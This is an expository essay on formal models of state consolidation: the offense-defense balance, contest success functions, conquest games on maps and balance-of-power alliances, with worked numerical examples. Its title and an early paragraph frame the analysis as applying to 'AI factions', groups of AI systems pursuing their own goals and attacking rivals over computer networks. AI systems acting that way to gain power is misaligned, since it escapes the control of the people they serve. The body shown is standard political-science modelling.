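# The Offense-Defense Balance in Models of State Consolidation, and What Cyberattacks Would Mean for AI Factions

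## What models mean by the offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war, is the amount of resources an attacker needs to take something, relative to the amount the owner needs to keep it. Political scientists mostly use it to explain why wars and arms races start, but they also use it to explain consolidation, the fall in the number of independent actors as some absorb others. Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, cites the historian Charles Tilly for Europe's fall from about five hundred independent political units at the start of the early modern period to some twenty by the twentieth century. He also quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who argued in 1981 that innovations favoring the offense stimulate expansion and the consolidation of state systems by empires or great powers. Gilpin's example was the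 Napoleonic revolution in warfare.

Researchers have modeled consolidation with equations and computer simulations. The models are quite similar, but some end in hegemony, with one actor in control (a "universal empire" if it holds everything), and others end as plural systems, in which several independent actors survive. The economists Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, derive a tendency to hegemony whenever outsiders have little influence. Cederman started one simulation with 900 small units and still had 66 larger states after 500 steps. In the model that Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin describe in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, villages merge through war into large but unstable polities.

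A common hypothesis is that the way a system of states ends up depends more on the relative difficulty of attack and defense than on the states' rules for choosing when to fight. If so, the same might be true of other rivals, such as AI factions, which are groups of AI systems that pursue their own goals in rivalry with other such groups and could attack each other through computer networks. However, "the difficulty of attack and defense" can refer to several different quantities.

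### The loop

Most of these models repeat the same loop. Each actor holds some resources, compares its strength with a neighbor's, and either attacks or holds back. If it attacks and wins, it absorbs the loser, and the loop repeats on the new map. In the Gavrilets model, the winner may absorb all or only part of the loser, according to a summary by NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gavrilets worked. Cederman's version has five phases per step: states draw resources from their provinces, spread them across their borders, decide at each border whether to fight, fight, and redraw the map.

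Conquest makes further conquest easier, because a state that has absorbed a neighbor usually has more resources to fight the next one. In Cederman's draft, no province can secede, and a large state collapses only when an attacker takes its capital. For several states to survive, something must therefore stop the conquests, or keep undoing them, before one state holds everything. In Cederman's simulation, the fighting dies down when neither side is ready to attack across any border, but it can resume because each decision depends partly on chance. The Gavrilets model does include secession, so a large state can also shrink without being defeated.

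### Jervis's definition

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense as having the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold than to move forward and take. He then separated two questions that the term "offense-defense balance" combines.

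One of them concerns money. Must a state spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack? Suppose a dollar of defense offsets two dollars of offense. If one state adds 100 to its forces, its neighbor restores its old level of security with 50, the first state answers with 25, and the race fades out. If the ratio runs the other way, the answers go 100, 200, 400, and no level of arms satisfies both. (The figures are invented; Jervis makes the argument in words.)

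The other question is whether a state, given the forces both sides already have, does better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Jervis thought this mattered most for short-run stability, since a state that gains by striking first has a reason to turn a crisis into a war. The two kinds of advantage often go together, and he expected states to expand in periods when quick victories were available. But a state can gain by striking first even when territory is hard to take. A surprise attack might destroy half of a rival's army and leave the rival's territory as hard to occupy as before.

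The spending question matters more for consolidation, and it is the one captured by the definition at the top of this section. Many conquest models also have little room for the timing question. In Cederman's simplified combat, for example, battles destroy no forces, so a state gains little merely by firing first.

Two of Jervis's remarks suggest that a strong defense may not be enough to keep a system plural. He says that aggression becomes next to impossible if the defense has enough of an advantage *and* the states are roughly equal in size, but states don't stay equal in a model where the winners grow. A state that can hold off three times its own strength is safe from its equals, but it may not be safe from a neighbor that has already absorbed four of them. He also points out that an attacker who can set up defenses quickly gets to keep what he seized at the start. A defensive advantage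 helps whoever holds the ground, even if they have just conquered it. In the First World War, the power of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the German army out of France.

### Six quantities under one name

A modeler has to turn "easier to take than to hold" into a number. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes measuring either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources, or the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Formal models use these measures and several others. The table shows six, with invented numbers for a state called North, which has 200 units of power, and its neighbor South, which has 100.

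| Quantity | Example | Effect of a higher value on consolidation | Whom a higher value favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack threshold: the ratio of forces above which an actor attacks, or above which an attack tends to succeed | At 1.5, North attacks now; at 2.2, it waits until it has 220 | Should slow it | The defender |
| Defender's multiplier: the factor by which a force counts for more when it defends | At 3, South's 100 fight like 300, and North fails | Should slow it | The defender |
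| Decisiveness: how strongly a lead in fighting effort becomes a lead in winnings | At 1, North wins 67% of the time; at 3, 89% | Should speed it | The stronger side, whoever attacks |
| War cost: the share of its power that a participant loses by fighting, whoever wins | At 10%, North and South end with 180 and 90; at 40%, with 120 and 60 | Should slow it | Neither of the two; states that stayed out gain on both |
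| Returns to conquest: how much of what is captured the victor can use afterwards | At 80%, taking all of South's 100 adds 80; at 10%, it adds 10 | Should speed it | The winner, after the war |
| Distance decay: the loss of usable power with distance from an actor's center | At 10% per step, North's 200 count as 118 five steps away; at 30%, as 34 | Should slow it and cap the size of states | Whoever fights nearer home, usually the defender |

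Decisiveness comes from a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In the usual form, a side with effort $A$ against effort $B$ wins with probability

$$\frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m},$$

and the exponent $m$ is the decisiveness. The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that rivals can go on coexisting without a ruler only if this number is low enough and their incomes stay above a minimum. It is tempting to read high decisiveness as "the offense is strong". But the formula doesn't contain an attacker. A side that attacks with 80 against 100 wins 44% of the time at $m = 1$ and only 34% at $m = 3$, so for this attacker, higher decisiveness is bad news.

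The last column of the table therefore matters when drawing conclusions from a model. The defender's multiplier is an offense-defense balance in Jervis's sense, and so is the attack threshold when it describes which attacks succeed. Distance decay comes close. War cost, decisiveness and returns to conquest change how much fighting pays or how fast a lead grows, without favoring attack over defense as such. If many states survive in a simulation because wars are costly, that is evidence that the cost of war matters, but not yet evidence about the *relative* cost of attacking and defending.

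The six also interact, sometimes so strongly that no single one of them has a fixed effect. Let a state with power $a$ beat a neighbor with power $b$, let each lose a share $c$ of its power in the war, and let the victor be able to use a share $r$ of what the loser has left. The victor ends with $(1-c)(a + rb)$, which is more than it started with only if

$$\frac{rb}{a} > \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With North at 200, South at 100 and returns of 80%, victory makes North stronger as long as the war destroys less than about 29% of each side's power. With returns of 10%, the limit drops to about 5%. If North were ten times South's size, the limit would be about 7% even with returns of 80%, because a loss set as a share of total power is largest for the largest state. An empire in such a model can therefore win every war and still become weaker. Van Evera makes the related point that when conquest is easy,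 resources become more cumulative and small gains can open the way to hegemony.

Distance decay can also overlap with returns to conquest, depending on where the modeler puts it. In the table it weakens an army far from home. Cederman applies it to taxes instead. A capital collects from a province at distance $d$ the fraction

$$f(d) = 0.2 + \frac{0.8}{1 + (d/3)^{10}}$$

of what the province yields. That comes to 99% at distance 2, 60% at distance 3 and 24% at distance 4, and it levels off at 20% beyond that. His states meet a cliff a few squares from the capital, after which each new province is worth about a fifth of a near one. A modeler who reports the effect of "distance" in such a world is also reporting the effect of poor returns to conquest.

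### Decision rules, and where they hide

A decision rule determines whether an actor attacks, joins an alliance or stays out. Cederman's states all follow the same rule. They stay at peace with a peaceful neighbor unless they are sufficiently superior to it, in which case they launch an unprovoked attack. If attacked, they fight until the battle ends in victory or a draw. Collective security is a very different rule, under which a state never attacks and always helps the victim of an attack if asked. The EARTH simulation tests foreign-policy rules against the losses war causes.

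The attack threshold covers two ratios: the one at which attacks succeed, which is a fact about combat, and the one at which a state chooses to attack, which is part of its decision rule. Jervis's account of 1914 shows how much the two can differ. Statesmen had learned from Bismarck's quick wars that the offense had the advantage, and they acted on it, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Cederman lowers both ratios together when he introduces a new offensive technology into his simulation. This is reasonable for a state that understands its own weapons, but any consolidation that follows could come from the weapons or from the greater readiness to use them, and we can't tell which from the run alone.

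Van Evera also blurs the line between costs and rules by counting defensive alliances, and the readiness of offshore powers to step in against an aggressor, as part of the balance. This makes sense for explaining why wars happen, since a state with loyal allies is harder to conquer. But a comparison between costs and rules has to count alliances as rules. If a promise to help a victim counted as a high cost of attack, every success of a decision rule would count as a success of the balance, and the hypothesis could not be falsified.

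Making attacks easier doesn't automatically lead to more of them, either. Van Evera discusses an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that easy conquest should make states more careful, because a war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera grants that the argument seems deductively sound but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way. He may be right about policymakers, but in a model, the modeler chooses a decision rule that determines whether states respond to an offensive advantage boldly or cautiously. The "push" in the third column of the table therefore assumes a rule under which states attack when they expect to gain.

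### What it takes for one input to matter more

Sensitivity analysis is the natural tool for comparing the effects of the offense-defense balance and a model's rules. It involves rerunning or re-solving the model with changed inputs to see which ones change the result. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain a prediction is, while sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. On this approach, "the balance matters more than the rules" means that the outcome changes more when the balance varies across its tested range than when the rules vary across theirs.

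The trouble is in the words "tested range". Take an invented model in which the number of surviving states is

$$S = 1 + 0.2w + 0.1h,$$

where $w$ is the war cost in percent and $h$ is the percentage of states that always help a victim. One researcher varies both from 0 to 50. War cost then accounts for a change of 10 survivors and the helping rule for 5, so war cost looks twice as important. A second researcher thinks that real wars cost between 5% and 15% and tries every share of helpers from none to all. Now war cost moves the result by 2 survivors and the rule by 10. Nobody has touched the model.

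This also happens outside toy examples. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) warns that a range with extreme bounds can rank inputs considerably differently than a narrower one. It cites Paleari and Confalonieri, who recommend a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis, in which the modeler collects the ranges used in earlier applications of the model, draws many plausible ranges from them, and repeats the ranking for each. For models of states, the equivalent would be to find out how much superiority real attackers have needed and how much real foreign policies have differed before comparing the two.

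Decision rules make this harder because they don't come on a scale, so their "range" is whatever list of rules the modeler tried. If the list includes a rule under which nobody ever attacks, all 900 states survive and the rule appears to decide everything. A defender's multiplier so high that no attack can succeed has the same result and makes the balance appear to decide everything, but we learn little from either case.

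Even with sensible ranges, changing one input at a time can mislead. According to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), most modelers use this method, and published analyses often leave almost the whole space of possible combinations unexplored. If only one input has changed, it must be responsible for any difference in the result, but *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that this is true only at that point in the space. With the six quantities above and one decision rule, each at a high or a low setting, there are 128 combinations, and changing one input at a time from a single starting point visits 8 of them. Suppose that states survive only when the war cost is high *and* their neighbors come to help. A researcher who starts with a low war cost and no help sees no effect from raising the war cost alone or from adding help alone,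 and concludes that neither matters.

### The claim and what would count against it

The strict form of the hypothesis is that the relative cost of taking and holding determines whether a system of rivals ends in hegemony or stays plural, and that varying the decision rules over a plausible range changes the outcome less. In the looser form, which includes all six quantities, the costs and profits of fighting matter more than the decision rules. A result about war cost or decisiveness can support the looser form without testing the strict one.

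The most direct evidence against either form of the hypothesis would be a model in which costs stay fixed and a believable change of rule turns an empire into a plural system, or the reverse. The hypothesis would also be weaker if moving the balance across a realistic range barely changed the number of survivors, or changed it in the wrong direction. A change in the wrong direction is possible, since Cederman reports that setting his threshold too high reduces the number of states. A third factor could also outweigh both costs and rules, as the influence of outsiders might in Levine and Modica's model. And if costs mattered more than rules only for one choice of ranges, or from one starting point, the hypothesis would lose most of its content even if the individual results were correct.

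## When many fighters can coexist in contest models

Economists have mostly studied decisiveness by asking when armed rivals can coexist without a ruler. Hirshleifer called this situation anarchy and argued that it can be a stable order. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. In each case, the contestants can divide their effort between using resources and fighting over them.

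### Paying for fights out of earlier winnings

Suppose two contestants hold resources $R_1$ and $R_2$. Each spends part of them, $F_1$ or $F_2$, on fighting and produces income with the rest. The fighting decides how they divide the total:

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^m$$

The exponent $m$ is the decisiveness. But the contestants also pay for their fighting out of the resources they hold, so a side that gains ground can fight harder in the next round. Let $f$ be the fraction of its resources that a side spends on fighting, so that $F = fR$. Putting this into the formula and collecting the $R$ terms gives

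$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{m/(1-m)}$$

The new exponent is 1 when $m$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. Suppose North spends 33% of its resources on fighting and South spends 30%, so North's share is a tenth larger than South's. The table shows where the division between them settles.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Exponent $m/(1-m)$ | North's resources for each unit South holds |
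|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.36 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 12,500 |

At $m = 1$ the division never settles. If the two sides start out equal, the ratio of North's share to South's grows by a tenth every round and passes ten to one in round 25. At $m = 1.2$ it passes ten to one in round 9. South can't save itself by matching North's 33% when $m$ is above 1, because whichever side holds slightly more will pull away. Below 1, an accidental lead shrinks again once both sides fight equally hard.

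How hard will they fight? With $N$ contestants, each wants to maximize what it produces, which is $(1-f_i)R_i$. Spending a larger fraction on fighting brings in more resources but leaves less of them for production. If contestant $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the total and takes its rivals' fractions as given, its best choice satisfies

$$\frac{f_i}{1-f_i} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,(1-p_i)$$

When all $N$ are alike, each holds $1/N$, and solving for $f$ gives

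$$f = \frac{m(N-1)}{N-m}$$

The formula for $N$ contestants follows from the assumptions above and is not quoted from Hirshleifer. At $m = 0.5$, two contestants each spend a third of their resources on fighting, and ten each spend about 47%. The fraction stays below $m$ for any number of contestants. At $m = 0.9$, two contestants each spend 82% and ten each spend 89%. At $m = 0.99$, even two contestants each spend 98%. Contestants can coexist just below the limit, but they produce almost nothing.

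The result also depends on the formula's assumption that each contestant expects its rivals to keep spending the same *fraction* of their resources on fighting, and therefore to fight less if they lose resources. If each instead expects its rivals to keep spending the same *amount*, the best fraction to spend is $m(N-1)/N$. For two contestants, that is 25% instead of 33% at $m = 0.5$, and about half instead of nearly everything near $m = 1$.

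### A minimum income

Hirshleifer's other condition for lasting anarchy, the minimum income, limits how many contestants can survive. In the symmetric case, if the contestants share a total of $R$, each produces $R(1-m)/(N-m)$. If each needs at least $y$, the number that can survive is at most

$$N_{\max} = m + (1-m)\frac{R}{y}$$

Suppose the total is 1,000 and each contestant needs at least 60 to survive. If nobody had to fight, 16 contestants could survive. With decisiveness at $m = 0.2$, the number falls to 13, at $m = 0.5$ to 8, and at $m = 0.9$ to 2. At $m = 0.95$ only one can survive, even though the division between two equal rivals would still be stable. So in a poor enough world, consolidation can end in hegemony before decisiveness reaches 1.

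Hirshleifer says anarchy can break down in two ways. It can turn into a more organized system, such as a hierarchy, which is the natural result when one side's lead keeps growing. Or it can dissolve into what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move. His example is fish in the open sea, which don't defend territories because their food moves around. Models of conquest usually leave amorphy out because land stays in one place. Amorphy would matter more for rivals who fight over things that are hard to fence in.

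### Ratios and differences

The formula used so far is the *ratio form* of the contest success function, because only the ratio of the two efforts matters: 200 against 100 has the same result as 20 against 10. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a *difference form*, in which a side with effort $A$ against effort $B$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{k(B-A)}}$$

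Here $k$ sets the decisiveness. With $k = 0.04$, a force of 20 beats a force of 10 about 60% of the time, but 200 beats 100 about 98% of the time. If states grow by absorbing each other, the same proportional lead becomes more decisive as they grow.

Under the ratio form, a side that doesn't fight loses everything to any opponent who makes the slightest effort. So total peace can't be an equilibrium, since a single soldier could take the whole prize from an unarmed opponent. Under the difference form, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 and $k = 0.04$. Starting from total peace, a side's first unit of effort costs 1 and raises its share by one percentage point, which is worth 1. Neither side gains by arming, and each keeps half the prize.

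One side may also submit. If the prize is worth 400 to one contestant and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%. Hirshleifer finds this plausible for nations, because a victor who meets no resistance still has to find the spoils and carry them off. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* later found that the difference form always has exactly one equilibrium, which is peace, submission, insurgency or war. Better weapons often drive the contestants into conflict and less often resolve it.

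Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that don't lose their effectiveness, and the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. He also thought that extra troops help most in battle when the two sides are nearly equal, as the difference form implies. Under the ratio form with $m = 3$, a side facing an enemy force of 100 gains most from extra troops when its own force is about 79. The military analyst Trevor Dupuy had drawn curves for fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, and most of them were steepest near equality. Hirshleifer's evidence is about battles, though, and the outcome of a war can depend on many other things.

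### Decisiveness and the defender's multiplier

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* show how to add an advantage for one side without touching decisiveness: multiply that side's term by a factor $\lambda$. At equal effort, the favored side's odds are then $\lambda$ to one, whatever the exponent. If the advantage belongs to whoever defends and multiplies the defending force itself by $q$, an attacker with force $A$ beats a defender with force $D$ with probability

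$$\frac{A^m}{A^m + (qD)^m}$$

The next table gives the attacker's chances against a defending force of 100.

| Attacking force | $m=1$, no multiplier | $m=3$, no multiplier | $m=1$, multiplier of 3 | $m=3$, multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 11% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 200 | 67% | 89% | 40% | 23% |
| 400 | 80% | 98% | 57% | 70% |

With a multiplier of 3, an attacker needs a force of 300 rather than 100 for even chances. Greater decisiveness makes the chances change more steeply around that point, so it lowers the chances of an attacker with 200 and raises those of an attacker with 400.

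$m$ and $\lambda$ also have opposite effects on military spending in the model in these notes, in which two nations fight over a prize of fixed value. With $m = 1$ and no advantage for either nation, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. If one has an advantage of $\lambda = 3$, both spend only 19%, because the weaker nation has less to gain from fighting and the stronger one is less threatened. Raising $m$ to 1.5 instead, with neither nation at an advantage, increases each nation's spending to 37.5%.

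Both nations spend the same amount even if one is much richer, as long as the poorer one can spend a quarter of the prize's value. This is Hirshleifer's "paradox of power", in which a poorer contestant compensates by committing a larger share of its resources. The effect favors plural systems, but a nation with resources below that threshold can't match its rival's spending.

### Far-sighted rulers on a map

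*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) adds geography to the contest. Each kingdom has resources and borders certain others. A ruler is picked at random and either stays at peace or attacks a series of neighbors one after another, each time with everything he has. The winner of a fight takes the loser's entire kingdom, and the loser is out of the game. If the ruler chooses peace, another is picked at random, and the game ends when every remaining ruler has declined to attack. Each ruler tries to maximize the resources he expects to hold at the end, and reasons backward from there to work out what the others will do.

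The results depend on which side gains on average from a single fight. A technology of war is *rich rewarding* if the richer side does and *poor rewarding* if the poorer side does. Suppose North has 200 and South has 100. At $m = 2$, North wins 80% of the time and ends up with 240 on average. At $m = 0.5$, North wins only 59% of the time and ends up with 176 on average, while South ends up with 124. Under the ratio form, the switch comes at $m = 1$, where neither side gains or loses on average.

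The technology also determines whether a ruler does better by attacking at once or waiting. Suppose there are three kingdoms with 100 each. At $m = 2$, a ruler who attacks the other two in turn has a 40% chance of winning everything. If he lets them fight first and then attacks the winner, who has 200, his chance drops to 20%. At $m = 0.5$, waiting is better, giving him a 41% chance compared with 29% for attacking at once.

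Dziubiński and colleagues use these two properties to prove that a rich-rewarding technology always leads to hegemony if the map is connected. The richest ruler can always find a sequence of victims who are each weaker than he is by the time he reaches them. He gains on average from each fight, so he will attack. The other rulers know this, and waiting only means facing a larger enemy later, so even the poorest attacks as soon as he gets the chance, at least while three or more rulers are left. The shape of the map affects who wins, but hegemony still follows when there are few borders.

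The proof relies partly on a ruler being able to fight a series of wars before anyone else can react. The economists therefore also tried a version in which a ruler can fight only one war before the next random pick. They proved that hegemony still follows if only one ruler has such a sequence of weaker victims. For cases with several such rulers, they calculated the equilibrium for many thousands of random maps with ten kingdoms and exponents from 2 to 32, and all of them ended in hegemony.

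The winner's rise speeds up over time. With ten equal kingdoms and $m = 2$, a conqueror has a 50% chance of winning his first fight, 80% for the second and 99% for the ninth. In the journal version, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2021) find this pattern of slow, uncertain growth followed by rapid expansion consistent with the rise of the First Chinese Empire.

A poor-rewarding technology ($m < 1$) doesn't guarantee that several kingdoms survive. The outcome also depends on how equal their resources are at the start. If one kingdom is rich enough, everyone wants to fight for it, and the wars continue until a single ruler is left. If no kingdom is much richer than the others, there can be peace from the start, or some wars followed by peace. Fear of escalation keeps the peace. A poor ruler would gain from a single fight with a richer neighbor, but that fight would give everyone a reason to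 keep fighting until one ruler is left, and he expects that to leave him worse off than he is now. In random examples with ten kingdoms, peace was more frequent when their resources were more similar.

At $m = 0.5$, Hirshleifer's contestants can coexist while fighting forever, because each fight only shifts the division between them. On this map, every fight removes a ruler, so several can coexist only if the fighting stops. Outcomes can therefore differ even with the same exponent, depending on how much a loser keeps.

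The same technology can also be poor rewarding while kingdoms are small and rich rewarding once they grow. In the difference form with $k = 0.04$, a kingdom with wealth of 20 loses on average from fighting one with 10, but a kingdom with 200 gains from fighting one with 100. The switch comes when the kingdoms' wealth passes $1/k$, or 25. A system of many small kingdoms could therefore last a long time, until a few mergers make the kingdoms large enough for the richer ones to gain from fighting.

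### Adding a defensive advantage and the costs of war

The hegemony theorem is about decisiveness, since its formula treats attacker and defender alike. A defender's multiplier changes the result considerably. With a multiplier of $q$ and $m$ above 1, a richer ruler gains on average from a single attack only if his resources exceed his victim's by a factor of more than

$$q^{\,m/(m-1)}$$

If defenders fight at double strength, an attacker needs 64 times his victim's resources when decisiveness $m$ is 1.2, four times when $m = 2$, and little more than twice when $m$ is very high.

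Suppose the ruler of one of ten equal kingdoms, each with 100, attacks the other nine in turn at $m = 2$. Without the multiplier, he has a 30% chance of taking everything and ends with 302 on average. If defenders fight at double strength, his chance falls to less than 4% and his average to about 36, well below the 100 he would keep by not attacking. This is a change in the offense-defense balance in the strict sense, and it makes conquest a bad choice for optimizing rulers. However, it protects rulers only while they are roughly equal, as Jervis thought. A ruler who starts with more than 400 among neighbors with 100 still gains, on average, from every fight.

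Dziubiński and colleagues also studied wars in which each fight destroys a fixed share of both sides' resources. With a rich-rewarding technology, hegemony still emerges if the losses are small, and permanent peace follows if they are large. At intermediate losses, a rich ruler leaves his smallest neighbors alone because they aren't worth the losses, and leaves near-equals alone because he might lose to them.

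As a result, a small state can keep two large ones from fighting. Suppose three states lie in a line with resources of 10, 1.5 and 9, a war destroys 20% of resources, and $m = 16$, so that the stronger side usually wins. The ruler with 10 would attack the one with 9 if they shared a border, because he would end up with 12.8 on average. But he has to conquer the small state first, which would leave him with 9.2, barely more than his remaining rival. Fighting on would bring his average down to about 8.5. Either way he would have less than the 10 he started with, so he stays at peace. If the middle state had more than about 1.8, somebody would attack.

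Higher losses from war don't always favor peace, though. If the rulers hold back because they fear escalation, higher losses can make a first attack safer by making it less likely that everyone else will join in afterwards.

### What changes when the contestants choose differently

The contestants in these models all optimize. Optimizing is also a decision rule, and the economists mostly hold it fixed while they vary the technology of war. Their results show that when all contestants optimize, technology can determine whether hegemony or a plural system emerges. They would also have to vary the decision rule to show that technology matters more than the rule does.

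Some of this can be done with the existing models. Suppose the rulers on the map face no war losses or defensive advantage, and each considers only the next fight. If $m$ is below 1, the poorer of two unequal neighbors gains on average by attacking, so he attacks. If $m$ is above 1, the richer one does. Either way, the wars continue until one ruler holds everything, and decisiveness affects only which ruler that is. The peace that Dziubiński and colleagues found below 1 therefore depends entirely on the rulers' ability to foresee what their first attack would set off. The contest technology is the same whether rulers are short-sighted or foresighted, and neither assumption is far-fetched. At least for decisiveness, this is evidence against the hypothesis, of the kind sought in the previous section.

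Foresight does not always change whether rulers attack. With a rich-rewarding technology, if a war destroys more than half of both sides' resources, the richer side ends up worse off even if it wins, and the poorer side loses on average, so neither short-sighted nor far-sighted rulers attack. Foresight matters most where the technology does not determine the outcome.

The outcome also depends on whether each contestant is a single decision-maker, as Hirshleifer assumed. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken 2006) instead models groups whose members decide for themselves and face a collective action problem. In a group of ten that shares its winnings equally, a member who gives up a day's production to fight loses all of that production but gets only a tenth of the gain, so members have a reason to fight less. Hausken found that fighting and production can then coexist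 in a stable equilibrium even when decisiveness is above 1, where the equilibrium in Hirshleifer's model breaks down. As decisiveness rises, Hausken's equilibrium becomes easier to upset and fewer groups can survive, but there is no sharp limit.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. At $m = 2$, attacking South turns North's 200 into an average of 240, but with a 20% chance of losing everything. If North's ruler values resources by their square root, so that each additional unit is worth less to him, attacking is worth 13.9 to him and peace is worth 14.1, so he doesn't attack. Dziubiński and colleagues note that risk aversion works like a cost of war in their model. An observer who sees only peace therefore can't tell whether the cost of war or the ruler's caution produced it.

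Alliances make the largest difference. In a variant of the map model, Dziubiński and colleagues let the other rulers pool their resources to defend any ruler who is attacked. If decisiveness is high and anyone can join, hegemony arises only if one ruler holds more than half of all resources. In one of their examples, the largest of ten kingdoms holds 23 of 128 units, so nobody can profitably attack under these conditions. Without alliances, a rich-rewarding technology leads to hegemony.

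Geography can remove this protection. Suppose nine kingdoms lie in a line, and the middle one has 5 units while the others have 1 each. The outer kingdoms hold 8 of the 13 units, but if they can't ally across the attacker's land, each side can muster only 4. The middle kingdom can then conquer one side after the other.

Dziubiński and colleagues only sketch their alliance results. They work out which alliances would be strong enough to stop an attacker, but not whether each ruler would want to join.

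## Formal models of conquest and balancing among many states

A ruler will join an alliance against an attacker only if he expects to do worse by staying out. In the 1980s, some political scientists studying that choice concluded that it can let states survive without any defensive advantage. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modeled an international system as a game without binding agreements. He found that when states compete over a fixed total, systems of two to five states can be stable, conflicts of interest promote stability, and three is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable number of states.

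Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether competition and self-interest alone can keep every state in existence. The states in their model all want more of a single resource, which also determines who wins a war. They concluded that all states survive in at least one such world, though it is an abstract one.

In these models, a system is stable when every state in it can guarantee its own survival (Van Belle 1998, *Balance of Power and System Stability*). It is *resource stable* if every state can also keep its resources. Resources can therefore keep moving between states in a system that is stable but not resource stable.

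### Why a weak state may be spared

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. North has 40 units, South has 35 and East has 25. The larger side always wins, war destroys nothing, and defenders have no advantage. Each state cares about survival first and resources second. This is much like Niou and Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), where leaders temper their desire for resources with the goal of survival.

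If North takes East while South stands by, North will have 65 and can take South next. South therefore helps East, and North doesn't attack because it would have 40 against their combined 60. South's rivalry with North is enough to make it help, even if it has no goodwill toward East. This illustrates how conflicts of interest can promote stability.

North and South could also attack East together. Neither can let the other end up with more than 50, so the only safe division gives 10 to North and 15 to South. East can prevent the attack by ceding 10 to North immediately. North then has the 50 it would have gained from the war, without having to trust South to respect the division. (This assumes that North prefers the gift when the amounts are equal.)

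North now has 50, South 35 and East 15. If North attacks East, South joins East and they hold North off with 50 against 50. If South attacks East, East can surrender to North, which would then have 65 and could conquer South. East has lost two fifths of its resources but survives, so the system was stable but not resource stable.

This protects only states whose resources can affect who wins. Suppose four states have 45, 45, 8 and 2 units of resources. Any coalition strong enough to win can do so without the smallest state, and that state can't bring any other to 50 even by giving away everything it has. One of the large states can conquer it without threatening the others. If one state starts with 60, it can conquer all the others. The combat rule is the same in all these cases, so who survives depends on the distribution of resources.

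Fighting in this example is as decisive as possible. On the map of Dziubiński and colleagues, such fighting led to hegemony unless the rulers pooled their forces. Here, three states survive because South considers what North would do after conquering East. If South looked only at the current war and stayed out, North would take East and then South. As with the short-sighted rulers on the map, changing the decision rule is enough to turn a system of several states into an empire, although this example is very artificial.

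A defensive advantage can even remove East's protection. Suppose North has a strength of 45, South 40 and East 15. Without a defensive advantage, South has to rescue East, because North would otherwise grow to 60 and conquer South. If defenders fight at double strength, North can still beat East, by 45 to 30, but even after growing to 60 it can't beat South, which defends with a strength of 80. South then no longer needs East to survive. It might still help East to stop North from growing, but if it doesn't, two states remain instead of three.

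### Friction

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, the working-paper version of the article, Niou and Ordeshook acknowledge how abstract their model is, comparing it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Adding realistic complications to the example quickly creates problems.

Suppose North's resources grow by 4% after East's gift, while those of the others stay the same. North then has 52 against a combined 50 and can conquer both. South and East may foresee this, but they can't win a preventive war, because before North grows the two sides are equal at 50 each. Errors are just as dangerous, since a state that misjudges its own strength by one unit can mistake a balance for a chance to win. If the outcome of battle is partly random, each side has an even chance of winning at 50 against 50, so holding half of all resources no longer guarantees a state's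 survival.

If each participant in a war loses a fifth of its resources, South loses 7 units by rescuing East. South will still intervene, because otherwise it will be conquered itself. With more states in the system, however, each possible rescuer can hope that another will intervene instead.

In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose added economic growth, preventive war, war costs and geography to the theory. The expanded theory revealed a basic conflict between the ideas of a "balancer" and a "central power".

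### Why hegemony lasts in Levine and Modica's model

Levine and Modica expect a single state to rule most of the time unless outsiders are strong. In the simplest version of their model, two societies compete for $L$ units of land, and a society can lose one unit per period to the other. The chance that society 1 loses land depends on the ratio

$$\phi_1 = \frac{A_0 + L_1 a_1}{A_0 + L_2 a_2}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the societies' holdings, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their power per unit of land, and $A_0$ is the strength of outsiders. Geographical barriers protect the outsiders, who disrupt both societies equally. If the ratio is below a threshold $\bar\phi$, which is greater than 1, society 1 loses a unit with a fairly high probability $p$. Above the threshold, the probability is only $p\,\varepsilon^{\phi_1-\bar\phi}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Every further point of superiority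 makes a loss much rarer.

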